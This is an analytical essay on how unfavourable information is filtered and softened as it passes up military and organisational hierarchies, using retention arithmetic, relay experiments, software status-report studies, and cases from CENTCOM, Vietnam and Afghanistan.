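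This was a higher standard for intelligence that field commanders had not confirmed, and the Inspector General did not find a deliberate rule against bad news. But the standard could have much the same effect as such a rule, because a commander who is training an Iraqi unit has less reason to confirm that it fled than that it advanced. One senior analyst did not suspect anyone of trying to make the situation look good, but still said that the demand for more proof made it harder to pass on a less favorable assessment.

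The investigators also found some of the edits that analysts had complained about. An editor had changed "flee" to "leave" in one draft, and "slow progress" had become "deliberate progress" in another. Where a draft stated that Iraqi forces had lost control of a city, the final version stated that they had given up its "severely damaged city center" and moved to nearby neighbourhoods. The Inspector General did not think any of these edits distorted a product's overall assessment, but they did soften the wording.

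Analysts also drew lessons from how their leaders treated people. In October 2014 Grove rebuked a staff officer in front of a large audience over a briefing slide about the effect of air strikes. According to the Inspector General, the slide had gone to the Pentagon before Grove or Austin saw it, and Austin objected because it differed from what Grove had told a visiting congressional delegation. Some analysts concluded that the officer was in trouble for making Islamic State look successful. Even a superior with a legitimate reason for anger can discourage bad news if the audience does not hear the reason.

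The leaders were slow to learn that their staff distrusted them. The officer in charge of the command's intelligence centre said he had told Grove eight or ten times that analysts believed a story was being imposed, but Grove remembered being told once.

#### Were the reports too optimistic?

Officials outside Central Command disagreed. The Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, saw no blatant discrepancies between the command's intelligence products and those of other agencies. The Joint Staff's director of intelligence thought that the command drew more positive conclusions than he did from the same sources. None of these officials believed that the command was deliberately distorting intelligence.

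A congressional Joint Task Force was more critical. In a 2016 interim report, the task force found that management changes from mid-2014 had led to products that conflicted with the judgments of many senior analysts. HSToday quotes its conclusion that the command's intelligence was "typically more optimistic than actual events warranted". This is compatible with the Inspector General's main finding, since leaders can produce over-optimistic reports without meaning to. Garamone reports in *DoD Investigation Clears Central Command Intelligence Leaders* that Austin's successor, General Joseph Votel, called the allegations unsubstantiated but said that the command was acting on the recommendations.

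### When stricter checking is justified

US military doctrine allows a higher burden of proof for subjects that are controversial, complex or of interest to policymakers. The best defence of applying a higher standard to alarming claims is that they are often improbable, and improbable claims need more evidence. This defence works only if headquarters is equally strict about surprising good news. After Mosul fell, another Iraqi retreat was hardly surprising, and a report of a sudden Iraqi victory would have deserved at least as much checking.

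False alarms and missed warnings both do harm, and the right standard for acting on a report depends on which does more. Let F be the harm from acting on a false report and M the harm from ignoring a true one. If the report has a probability p of being true, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F from acting and p × M from ignoring it. Acting is therefore better when p is greater than F / (F + M).

How sure a headquarters should be of bad news before acting on it depends on how much worse it would be to act on a false report than to ignore a true one. Suppose a brigade headquarters hears from one unconfirmed source that the enemy has taken Hill 214. It could wake a reserve company and move it closer. If ignoring a true report would be ten times as bad as moving the company for nothing, headquarters should move it whenever the report has more than about a 9 percent chance of being true. Headquarters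 could also shell the hill, but if B Company is still there, the shells will kill its soldiers. If that mistake would be ten times as bad as failing to shell the enemy, headquarters should be at least 91 percent sure before it fires.

These thresholds apply to acting on a report. Passing it to the next echelon with the words "one source, unconfirmed" has much smaller drawbacks, though a commander who reads dozens of unconfirmed warnings every day may start to ignore them, and a 200-word summary has room for only a few. A headquarters short of space can select reports by importance and apply the same rule to good news. Waiting for a second source makes sense when one is likely to arrive in time to be useful, which was often not the case in Iraq in 2014.

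Central Command generally preferred confirmed intelligence but made an exception for threats to American troops. Its leaders accepted a single source for these, and in at least one case the command quickly sent an unconfirmed report to deployed forces with a caveat. But nobody had put the exception in writing. The Department of Defense Inspector General warned that an analyst who knew only the general preference might have held back a report that troops needed.

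## How small changes add up over several echelons

The disputed edits at Central Command took place inside one headquarters. When a report passes through several, each staff works from the version written by the staff below, so changes that hardly matter at one echelon can add up to a serious error by the time the report reaches a general. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote a 1966 lecture by the economist Kenneth Boulding, who thought that the leaders of large, authoritarian organizations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

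### Theories of loss in a hierarchy

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran the classic experiments on relaying, which he published in 1920 and 1932. He passed stories and arguments along a line of people, each of whom reproduced the version they had received. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few steps, and some opinions turned into their opposites. Participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. In one experiment, 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

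In 1958 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Systematic Error on the Part of Human Links in Communication Systems* that people who relay messages make errors in predictable directions. They shorten the message, lose details and shift what remains towards what they expect or want to hear. Over a long chain, errors in the same direction add up instead of partly cancelling out, as random errors would.

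Gordon Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) applied similar reasoning to government offices. Downs had already proposed in a conference paper, *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), that officials' distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of correcting themselves. Officials at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions. Downs gave no evidence for this in the paper, because he had about 1,500 words left to summarize a 180,000-word book and cut all the explanations.

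Drake (2025), a Marine colonel, has since extended this line of thought to the armed forces in *Military Bureaucracy and Decision-Making*. Drake names Downs and Tullock as early influences and assumes that everyone in the chain of command seeks status and reputation. Drake says the theory has not been rigorously tested.

Williamson (1967) expressed accumulating loss as a formula in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is *a* between each pair of neighbouring levels, an organization with *n* levels carries out *a* to the power of *n* − 1 of the intentions set at the top. If the fractions differ, they are multiplied together, so when 90 percent of an instruction survives the first step and 95 percent of the remainder survives the second, 85.5 percent reaches the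 worker. Williamson applied the same reasoning to information travelling upwards. He expected losses even when subordinates fully share their superior's goals, and larger ones when they do not.

### The retention formula

The same arithmetic works for bad news. Let *r* be the retention rate, which is the share of unfavourable items in a report that survive one step of relaying. If *r* is the same at each of *n* steps, the share that reaches the top is *r* multiplied by itself *n* times:

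share arriving = *r*^*n*

Suppose each staff passes on four of every five unfavourable items it receives, so that *r* is 0.8. Few people would call that a cover-up, but B Company's report goes through four staffs, from battalion to corps, so only 41 percent of its bad news would reach the corps commander. If the corps reported to one more headquarters, 33 percent would reach the commander there.

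| Retention rate at each step | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 3% |

For half of the bad news to survive five steps, every staff would have to pass on 87 percent of it.

This loss is filtering, and it becomes softening only if staffs drop bad news more often than good. Suppose a day's reports contain ten good and ten bad items, and each staff keeps 90 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad. After one step, bad items make up 47 percent of the total, a change nobody is likely to notice. After five steps, they make up 36 percent. Each staff could truthfully say it passed on nearly the same mix it received.

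The formula assumes that every item has the same chance of surviving. If some items are more likely to survive than others, and those differences persist from staff to staff, more items will arrive than the formula predicts. For example, 80 of 100 unfavourable items might be so important that every staff keeps them, and the other 20 so trivial that the first staff cuts them all. The retention rate at the first step is still 0.8, but 80 items arrive after five steps instead of 33.

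Space limits have the opposite effect. In the corps of 180 companies, four rounds of summarizing reduce 36,000 words to 200. If staffs cut bad news by the same proportion as the total word count, less than 1 percent of it would reach the top. To keep *r* near 0.8, they would have to give bad news strong priority over everything else or describe it in far fewer words.

Some economists have disputed that losses multiply. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a constant percentage loss can affect only the information that is still correct. The two calculations give similar results when losses are small. A loss of 5 percent at each of five steps comes to 25 percent if the losses add and 23 percent if they multiply. If each step loses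 20 percent, nothing is left after five steps if the losses add, but about a third is left if they multiply.

### Ratings that improve by a few points

Addition better describes what can happen to ratings. Staffs cannot easily report 78 soldiers as 90, but they can judge that a unit is slightly readier than it reported. If each of *n* staffs raises a score by *b* points, the reported score is the true score plus *n* × *b*.

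B Company is at 60 percent of its full strength, which is red. Suppose each headquarters above it passed on the company's figure without averaging it with other companies' figures, and added 5 points for replacements that were due. The battalion would report 65, which is amber, the brigade 70, the division 75, and the corps 80, which is green. Each staff might have counted the same replacements, who had still not arrived.

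Software developers call this "green shift". A writer in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's uses the term for written reports whose status becomes greener with every "political filter" between sender and recipient. This is a practitioner's opinion, without data, but it describes well how small changes add up.

Honest mistakes add up more slowly than a consistent bias. Suppose each staff makes a random error of typically 5 points, as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10 points after four steps. A bias of 5 points at every step adds up to 20. After 16 steps, the random errors would typically total 20 points and the bias 80, so a small shared bias matters more relative to honest mistakes as the chain gets longer.

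### A green division with 19 red companies

Rules applied honestly can hide much more than the one red company in B Company's battalion. A division smaller than the one above might have three brigades, each with three battalions of three companies. Each of its 27 companies is rated green or red, and a larger unit is green if at least two of its three subordinate units are green.

The division is green if two of its three brigades are green. Each green brigade needs two green battalions, and each green battalion needs two green companies. The division can therefore be green with only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 green companies, even if the other 19 are red. Nobody has lied, because each commander who reports green can show that most of the units directly below are green.

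This is an extreme case. If chance alone decided which 8 companies were green, they would be in the right places about one time in a thousand. It is more likely if someone arranges it, for example by moving a strong company to a battalion that needs one more green rating.

The rule can hide good news just as easily. If 8 companies in the right places are red, the division is red even though the other 19 are green. In general, the rule exaggerates whatever most companies report, good or bad. If each company has a probability *p* of being green, independently of the others, its battalion is green with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Applying this formula three times gives the probability that the division is green.

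Softening biases the rule's results towards green. Suppose each headquarters applies the rule correctly but then finds a reason to report itself as green in one of every ten cases where it should be red.

| Chance that a company is green | Division green, rule applied honestly | Division green, one in ten reds changed at each headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 80% | 89% |

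When most companies are red, the division still comes out green one time in five under the honest rule, and almost half the time if ratings are occasionally generous.

### Why later staffs cannot recover lost news

A division commander who sees one green rating cannot tell whether 8 companies are green or all 27, because both cases produce the same report. Skill and honesty at the division cannot recover the difference. Wording can be ambiguous in the same way. "A further attack would put the position at risk" could come from a commander who expects to lose the hill or from one who is merely being careful. The general rule, known in information theory as the data processing inequality, is that processing a message cannot increase the information it contains about its source.

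A staff can still recover the news if it has another source. It can telephone the company, compare the supply depot's records or keep the original report attached to the summary. Downs argued that duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle levels look inefficient, but that top officials need them to check how much the official channel distorts information. This check works only if the second channel is independent of the first, because two staffs that both rely on the battalion's summary will agree with each other and repeat the same omission.

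In the dispute about Williamson's formula, Marris and Mueller thought effective monitoring could offset errors along the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. They are right about a staff that sees only the copy, but an inspector who visits B Company can see the original.

A drawback of skipping echelons is that the junior officer may be less candid with someone of much higher rank. At a retention rate of 0.8, four staffs together lose about 59 percent of the bad news. A company commander who reports straight to the corps commander would do worse only by leaving out more than that.

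### When superiors discount good news

Experienced superiors know that reports tend to be rosy and can correct for this. Downs described this in *Inside Bureaucracy* and called it counter-biasing. A corps commander who knows that four staffs have each added 5 points can read a reported 80 as 60.

The correction works only if the superior knows the size of the bias. Suppose one company is at 80 percent and its staffs report that figure honestly. The commander who subtracts 20 points will treat the company as red and may send it replacements that B Company needs more. The honest staffs also learn that accurate figures make their units look worse than they are, so they have a reason to start adding points.

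Missing items are harder to correct for than inflated scores. Suppose three problems reach the top after five steps. If each staff passed on 90 percent of the problems it received, there were probably about five to begin with. If each passed on 70 percent, there were about 18. Even a commander who knows the exact rate can estimate only how many problems are missing, not what they are.

Suspicion can also increase the bias it is meant to correct. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, interviewed 95 people involved in or overseeing nine information technology projects in one US state government. An oversight board audited all the projects and could cut off their funding. In some projects, the staff thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and reported defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their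 scrutiny, which made the staff more defensive. The researchers call this a "self-reinforcing cycle of distrust". They chose the projects for variety and relied on interviews, so the study is good evidence that the cycle occurs but cannot establish how often.

### Intermediaries who choose what to say

The retention formula assumes that each staff passively loses some of the information it passes up. Economists who study "cheap talk", meaning messages that can be sent without effort or penalty and that the recipient cannot verify, instead assume that every sender in the chain chooses its message to influence the final decision. In their models, the recipient knows this and interprets the message accordingly.

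Suppose a division sends ten trucks to any company it believes is short of ammunition and two to any company it believes has enough. A brigade learns that B Company is short, but it also wants trucks for its other units, so it would prefer that B Company get eight. The brigade can either report the shortage, which gets B Company ten trucks, or hide it, which gets B Company two. If it dislikes one truck too many as much as one too few, it will tell the truth, because ten is closer to eight than two is.

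If the brigade wanted only four trucks to go to B Company, it would report that the company had enough whether or not this was true. The division, knowing what the brigade wants, would learn nothing from its reports. The turning point is six trucks, halfway between the two possible responses. In this model, a small conflict of interest does no damage and a large one leaves the report with no information, whereas in the retention formula every link loses a little.

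*Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada, 2013) proves that in a chain of such intermediaries, adding a middle link can never improve the information that gets through if nobody randomizes. When people randomize, a middle link can help, partly because a blurred message provokes a less extreme response, so the original sender has less to fear from telling the truth. A battalion commander who passes on problems without saying which company has them may similarly encourage companies to report more, although brigade learns less from each report.

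These models are a reason to look at what each staff stands to gain before blaming the number of staffs. But they assume that people calculate precisely and know each other's aims. A tired operations officer who has only 40 words for each company may leave out the failed resupply run without any strategic motive.

### Evidence from software projects

Software project managers regularly report to executives whether their work is on schedule, often with the same green, yellow and red that armies use. Since the late 1990s, researchers have studied how these reports go wrong. They distinguish error, a manager's honest misjudgement of the project, from bias, the difference between what the manager believes and what the manager reports. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) combines the two in a probability model and finds that the reported status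 can differ greatly from the true one, and that the size of the gap depends heavily on the bias.

The best-known figures come from a 2007 study by Snow, Keil and Wallace. As Keil and colleagues summarize it, managers biased their status reports on high-risk projects 60 percent of the time, and the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. That means 40 percent of reports were too optimistic and 20 percent too pessimistic. If each of five echelons moved a colour rating up one step in 40 percent of cases and down one step in 20 percent, the average rating would rise by a full colour, ignoring ratings already at the top or bottom of the scale.

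The figures are less certain than they look, because they come from a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, not from comparing a large set of real reports with the true state of the projects. A later article for executives, *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), omits this caveat. It describes the study as a review of the records of 56 managers and applies the 60 percent to their reports in general.

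Anandasivam and Premm (2009), in *Biased project status reports*, surveyed 91 professionals in government agencies and found more bias in reports on projects that were large, important or poorly controlled. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, misreporting also increased with the difference in power between the manager and the executive. Pessimists gave the most accurate reports, because their pessimism tended to offset their errors. This suggests that managers' honest errors are too optimistic, so a staff that removed every deliberate distortion would probably still send up an optimistic report.

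All these studies concern a single step, from a manager to an executive. They support the assumption that reports are biased towards good news at each step, but they cannot confirm that the bias adds up, because none of them follows one report through several levels.

### Evidence from human relay chains

Relay experiments follow a message through several people, and the fullest one found that they amplified risk rather than softening it. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, set up 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The topic was triclosan, an antibacterial chemical with disputed side effects. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles for and against it, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded every conversation and tracked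 61 pieces of information.

Most of the information disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces, of which 13 reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. Across the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each piece had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at every step, a retention rate of 0.8. The rate did not differ significantly between types of information, such as side effects and personal anecdotes. The steady loss in the later steps fits the retention formula well. The heavier loss at the start may mean that some details were less likely to survive than others, and the least memorable went first.

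Moussaïd and colleagues also classified each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral, and found that alarming sentences survived better. The curves they fitted to their data imply that by the tenth person about 24 percent of the alarming sentences remained, compared with 11 percent of the reassuring ones. The last people in the chain therefore heard less bad news than the first, but it made up a larger share of what they heard. A general could likewise receive an alarming briefing that leaves out most of the actual problems.

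The direction of the change depended partly on what the participants already believed. They leaned towards worry before the discussions, with an average concern about chemicals of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who ended up more worried about triclosan also tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was only 0.25. Listeners moved about 45 percent of the way from their own view towards the tone of the message they heard.

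This last figure helps to explain how a group's expectations can replace the original message. In a simple example, each staff officer in a chain expects 20 percent of the news to be bad, and a company sends up a report in which 80 percent of it is. The first officer moves 45 percent of the way towards the report and arrives at 47 percent. If each officer's summary matches their own view, the next three summaries contain 32, 25 and 22 percent bad news. After four steps the summary is almost back to what the officers expected at the start, although each of them took the report they received seriously and adjusted to it.

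The simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues use a more realistic rule, in which senders add or drop individual statements. Messages often became more extreme than the group's starting view, even when the original message had opposed that view. Chains of like-minded people amplified the message most. Officers in a headquarters are like-minded in this way when they share the same training, briefings and hopes for a campaign.

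Participants in the experiment talked from memory, while staff officers can copy figures from a written report. Participants also had no career at stake and were not responsible for the bad news. Concern for their reputation would push officers to soften bad news, the opposite of the effect that worry about chemicals had on participants. The results are therefore better evidence about how much information a chain loses than about whether military reports soften or exaggerate bad news.

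Stress may matter too. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* used the same six articles but had participants write a message for another person. Alarm grew less when participants were under acute stress. If that holds for soldiers, a staff under fire might exaggerate a threat less than a calm one.

In another experiment, false reassurance did reach more people than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes the experiment, in which people in networks could signal to their neighbours that a situation was safe or dangerous. Safe signals began to spread more often than danger signals, whether or not a disaster was coming.

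The participants improved because they played several rounds and experienced the results. A military staff can learn the same way if it finds out which of its optimistic summaries were wrong. Units that leave after a tour of duty may never find out, and their replacements start without that experience.

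## Progress reports in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine

The archives of some wars hold both low-level reports and what higher headquarters wrote about the same events, so historians can compare them and find the step at which the content changed. This is a rough substitute for an experiment that follows a real military report through several headquarters, which nobody has run.

Of the three wars, Vietnam has the fullest public record. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, and a libel trial in the 1980s made many more documents public. Many of the military's assessments from Afghanistan remain secret. Outsiders checking reports from the war in Ukraine have mostly had to rely on video and public statements.

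### The battle of Ap Bac

On 2 January 1963, South Vietnamese forces attacked a battalion of communist Viet Cong guerrillas at Ap Bac, a village 35 miles southwest of Saigon. According to the *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records of the war, the South Vietnamese outnumbered the guerrillas four to one and had artillery, armour and helicopters. The Viet Cong shot down five helicopters, inflicted heavy casualties and escaped with minor losses. Three American advisers died.

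American officers advised South Vietnamese units at this stage of the war and reported through their own chain of command. Lieutenant Colonel John Paul Vann was the senior adviser to the division that fought at Ap Bac. His superiors were Colonel Porter, the senior adviser at corps level, and General Paul Harkins, who led the US command in Saigon (MACV). Harkins answered to Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, and Felt answered to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Within two weeks of the battle, the President or the military had at least six accounts of it.

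| Date in January 1963 | Report | Account of the battle |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Joint Staff memorandum for President Kennedy | The press has distorted the damage and the importance of the action, and the operation continues |
| 4th | US Army command in the Pacific to the Joint Chiefs | One of the bloodiest and costliest battles of the war, which will raise the enemy's morale |
| 4th | Harkins's report, which Kennedy received on the 7th | The South Vietnamese made errors, but mostly out of courage |
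| 9th | Vann's after-action report | The operation failed because of poor training, absent senior officers, fear of casualties and indiscipline |
| 10th | Felt to the Joint Chiefs | Inexperience and faulty intelligence led to mistakes, but there is good news elsewhere that the press ignores |
| 16th | Porter's comments on the battle | The South Vietnamese showed 15 weaknesses, 14 of them failures of command |

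Bad news got through the lower levels of command. Porter added to Vann's criticism rather than toning it down, and warned that the same weaknesses had appeared in most other operations in the region. The Army's Pacific command also gave the Joint Chiefs a blunt account two days after the battle.

The content changed at Harkins's headquarters, although Harkins was well informed. He reached the area early, heard a full briefing from indignant advisers, and told Felt that South Vietnamese commanders had missed a chance to destroy an enemy unit. But in the report that Kennedy received, Harkins praised the "guts" of the helicopter crews and concluded that the South Vietnamese had caught "a bear by the tail" and "got most of it". He wrote it five days before the date on Vann's report, so it was a separate account of the same events, not an edited version of Vann's text. Comparing drafts, as investigators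 later did at Central Command, would not have revealed the change.

Kennedy saw Harkins's report only because a newspaper article had worried him. In the article, which the *Washington Post* printed on 7 January, Neil Sheehan reported angry American advisers as saying that South Vietnamese infantrymen had refused orders to advance. Kennedy's staff responded to his concern by sending him Harkins's report, so although the press had served as a second channel of information, the reply still came through the official one. On the same day, the Joint Chiefs authorized General Earle Wheeler, the Army's chief of staff, to take a team to Vietnam and look into the conflicting reports.

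Vann continued to criticize the South Vietnamese leadership, sometimes within earshot of reporters, which displeased Harkins. After he returned to Washington, the Army scheduled him to brief the Joint Chiefs on 8 July 1963. According to Horne's index of declassified records, someone wrote "Canceled by CSA" on the schedule. CSA normally stands for the Army's chief of staff, then Wheeler. The index gives no reason. Vann left the Army later that year.

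Harkins had some grounds for optimism. According to HistoryNet, a document captured a few weeks after the battle showed that Viet Cong morale in the area had fallen sharply before it and that their control was slipping. Vann himself thought the organized Viet Cong units could be destroyed within a year under better leadership, and he complained that reporters had exaggerated the failures at Ap Bac. Harkins could reasonably have called the battle a setback in an improving campaign. But these grounds did not justify his claim that the South Vietnamese "got most of" an enemy who had escaped with minor losses.

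### The intelligence estimate of April 1963

Wheeler's team concluded that "the principal ingredients for eventual success" were in place. Its view helped overturn a much gloomier judgement by American intelligence agencies. Historians can follow the change almost draft by draft. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the CIA officer Harold Ford describes how the agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for senior officials, on South Vietnam's prospects. Ford helped write the first drafts, so he has a stake in the argument, but he quotes the documents at length and lists the CIA's own mistakes.

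The softening began inside the CIA, where the board supervising the staff who drafted the estimate toned down their pessimistic text somewhat. The version that representatives of all the agencies submitted on 25 February 1963 was still grim. It described "very great weaknesses", including poor morale, a lack of firm leadership at all levels and communist penetration of the South Vietnamese military. Only the State Department's representative thought the draft too pessimistic.

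Two days later, the director of central intelligence, John McCone, rejected the draft. He told the staff to consult "the people who know Vietnam best", meaning mostly senior officials responsible for American policy there, including Harkins, Felt and Wheeler. They all thought it was too bleak. Harkins wanted it to acknowledge "steady and notable progress". Felt dismissed accounts of South Vietnamese soldiers' brutality as charges from Radio Hanoi, the enemy's station. Wheeler wanted the criticism of South Vietnamese leadership "heavily qualified" and added that the American advisory team was very sensitive about it.

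The CIA staff defended their draft. One of them, George Carver, reported that working-level military intelligence officers agreed with it, as did nearly every mid-ranking officer the staff had interviewed after a tour in Vietnam. These views seldom appeared in MACV's official correspondence. But the board gave way, and the final estimate of 17 April began: "We believe that Communist progress has been blunted and that the situation is improving."

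Three weeks later, riots broke out in the city of Hue. By early November, South Vietnamese generals had overthrown and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem. McCone admitted that he had been wrong and apologized to the head of the estimates office.

McCone had himself doubted in June 1962 that the American effort would succeed, so he was not simply looking for good news. But that September the same board had judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba, shortly before American aircraft photographed them there. Ford thinks this failure almost certainly weakened McCone's confidence in the board. McCone's wish for a second opinion was reasonable, but he asked people to judge the success of their own programmes. Michael Forrestal, a White House official who had criticized the gloomy draft, recognized this mistake less than a year later, when he wrote that people responsible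 for operations had once again been responsible for evaluating the results.

Officials in Washington also had little chance of correcting the reports from Saigon. In 1963, Pentagon intelligence officers told the CIA that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had ordered MACV to send only finished intelligence reports. They said MACV's assessments were "becoming unassailable" because nobody in Washington could see the facts behind them. When the CIA's estimates staff could read long studies from the field in full, they found that the introductory summaries often showed "an optimism not supported by the details in the accompanying text". An official who read only the summary would have missed the bad news in the full study.

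The figures from Vietnam did not reliably show whether the war was being won. In May 1962, McNamara told Sheehan that "every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war". But many of these numbers came from South Vietnamese officials who adjusted them to please their superiors, and even accurate numbers could be ambiguous. For example, a drop in Viet Cong attacks on fortified villages could mean that the villages were safer, or that the Viet Cong controlled so many of them that they had no need to attack.

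The Pentagon Papers' *Phased Withdrawal of U.S. Forces in Vietnam, 1962-64* puts much of the blame for the "unfounded optimism" of American policy on the intelligence and reporting systems, but it defends the people who wrote the reports as honest, trained men who described what they believed to be true. Their reports contributed to McNamara's plan to bring most American personnel home by the end of 1965, which assumed that the South Vietnamese could by then cope with the Viet Cong. About 1,000 Americans left in December 1963, but a year later the number in Vietnam had risen to 23,000.

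That December, McNamara wrote that the countryside had been deteriorating since July far more than Washington had realized. He blamed "distorted Vietnamese reporting". That was only part of the explanation, because Vann and Porter had described the South Vietnamese army's weaknesses almost a year earlier. In October, State Department analysts had also pointed to a decline in the military statistics. The Pentagon objected so strongly that Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent McNamara what amounted to an apology and promised to coordinate military appraisals with the Defense Department. Another volume of the Pentagon Papers records that MACV's own report on 1963 had reached Washington by February 1964, with statistics that showed downward trends in almost every area.

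### The 1967 dispute over enemy strength

In 1967 the CIA and the US military command in Vietnam (MACV) disagreed about the size of the enemy force. MACV, under General William Westmoreland, counted just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought the true figure was closer to half a million.

Much of the disagreement was about the Viet Cong's village militia, part-time fighters who guarded hamlets and laid mines and booby traps. The two sides argued at three conferences that year, in Honolulu in February, at CIA headquarters in August and in Saigon in September. Blood writes in *Intelligence Drama* that the two sides seemed close to agreement early on, but the dispute broke out after MACV's intelligence organization changed leadership.

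On 20 August, Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, explained the command's concern in a cable. Including the militia would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, while MACV had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. Abrams expected reporters to draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the increase. In September, Carver, who now led the CIA's work on Vietnam, accepted a count that left the militia out. The final estimate in November described the militia but did not include them in the total.

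Ford attributes the outcome partly to political pressure and thinks the final figure was much lower than the communists' actual strength. He was serving abroad during this dispute, so he is a more detached witness to it than to the 1963 dispute.

The command had a serious defence for excluding the militia. Many of its members were women, old men and teenagers, and few had good weapons. They could not attack a town, and counting each as equal to a regular soldier would have overstated the threat. Reporters might also have mistaken a better count for a sudden growth in enemy strength. But MACV's earlier totals had included an estimate for the militia, and removing it just as new evidence showed that the militia was larger kept the total down. MACV could have published both figures and explained the difference, and Abrams's cable is strong evidence that concern about publicity was one reason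 it did not.

In 1975, Adams accused military intelligence of deliberately underestimating the enemy. CBS made a similar accusation in a 1982 documentary, and Westmoreland sued for libel. At the trial, MACV's former intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, testified that he had brought Westmoreland a cable with higher figures for enemy strength in May 1967, and that Westmoreland had held it back because he feared the political reaction. If McChristian remembered correctly, the higher figures were stopped within Westmoreland's own command, before the CIA was involved. Westmoreland denied suppressing intelligence. He dropped the suit in February 1985, before the jury reached a verdict, so no court decided whether anyone had acted dishonestly. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that the trial led to the release of a huge amount of information about American intelligence.

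### Afghanistan

Afghanistan, like Vietnam, had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so the coalition command (ISAF) relied on ratings, statistics and commanders' judgements. In *Are We Winning?*, Mushen and Schroden (2014) of CNA, a research organization that advises the US military, examined how the military had measured progress since Vietnam. They found that assessments for policymakers were often more optimistic than the military's internal, bottom-up assessments, or even contradicted them.

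Mushen and Schroden explain the gap by the needs of two audiences. A commander's staff need accurate information to plan the next operation, so they treat assessments sceptically. Policymakers in the capital decide whether to keep supporting the campaign, and an unfavourable report may lead them to stop. Mushen and Schroden observed some senior commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan choosing measures that supported the message they wanted to send. On this account, the content of an assessment changed when it passed from the military command to policymakers.

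Schroden had worked on assessments in both wars, so this is informed testimony. But he and Mushen do not print a low-level assessment next to the version policymakers read, or count how often the two differed, so their finding is better evidence that the change happened than of how large it was.

ISAF also kept changing how it measured progress. In 2009 its analysts combined many figures into weighted averages, which hid the causes behind the results. The head of the assessment group reportedly said, "Our metrics suck." General Stanley McChrystal, who took command that year, gave more weight to the written judgements of officers in the field. He also tried to make the assessments public, but his superiors overruled him. General David Petraeus returned to mostly numerical measures in 2010 and displayed progress on a scale from red to green. His successor, General John Allen, thought these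 products lacked context and replaced them with written answers to strategic questions. Some of these changes were made for good reasons, but together they made it hard to compare progress under one commander with progress under the last.

Researchers at RAND, another American research organization, reached similar conclusions. Common Dreams (2009) described a leaked RAND study for US Joint Forces Command that criticized a rigid reliance on indicators that meant little. Some officers measured their intelligence effort only by the money they paid to informants, and others had gone back to counting enemy dead. In *Self-Deception and the 'Conspiracy of Optimism'* (2019), Charles Vandepeer, a former Australian intelligence officer, cites a later RAND report on Iraq and Afghanistan as suggesting that senior leaders had emphasized the positive parts of reports whether or not the optimism was justified.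 He also cites an account of interagency meetings on Afghanistan at which officials modified assessments to show their superiors that progress was "assuredly being made".

*Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010), an audit by the US government's watchdog for the war, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), questioned how the coalition (ISAF) rated Afghan soldiers and police. ISAF later classified even the summary of these ratings. The blog Emptywheel quotes SIGAR's objection that this deprived Americans of "an essential tool" for judging the most expensive part of the reconstruction. SIGAR did not see how national totals would give insurgents a tactical advantage. Generals and members of Congress could still read the ratings in secret, but outsiders could no longer check them.

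SIGAR also interviewed hundreds of people for a project on the lessons of the war. The *Washington Post* obtained many of the interviews through lawsuits and published them in 2019. Colonel Bob Crowley, who advised commanders in Kabul in 2013 and 2014, told SIGAR that every data point had been altered to present the best possible picture. "Every" is probably an exaggeration, since Crowley was speaking after years of disappointment to interviewers who had asked what went wrong.

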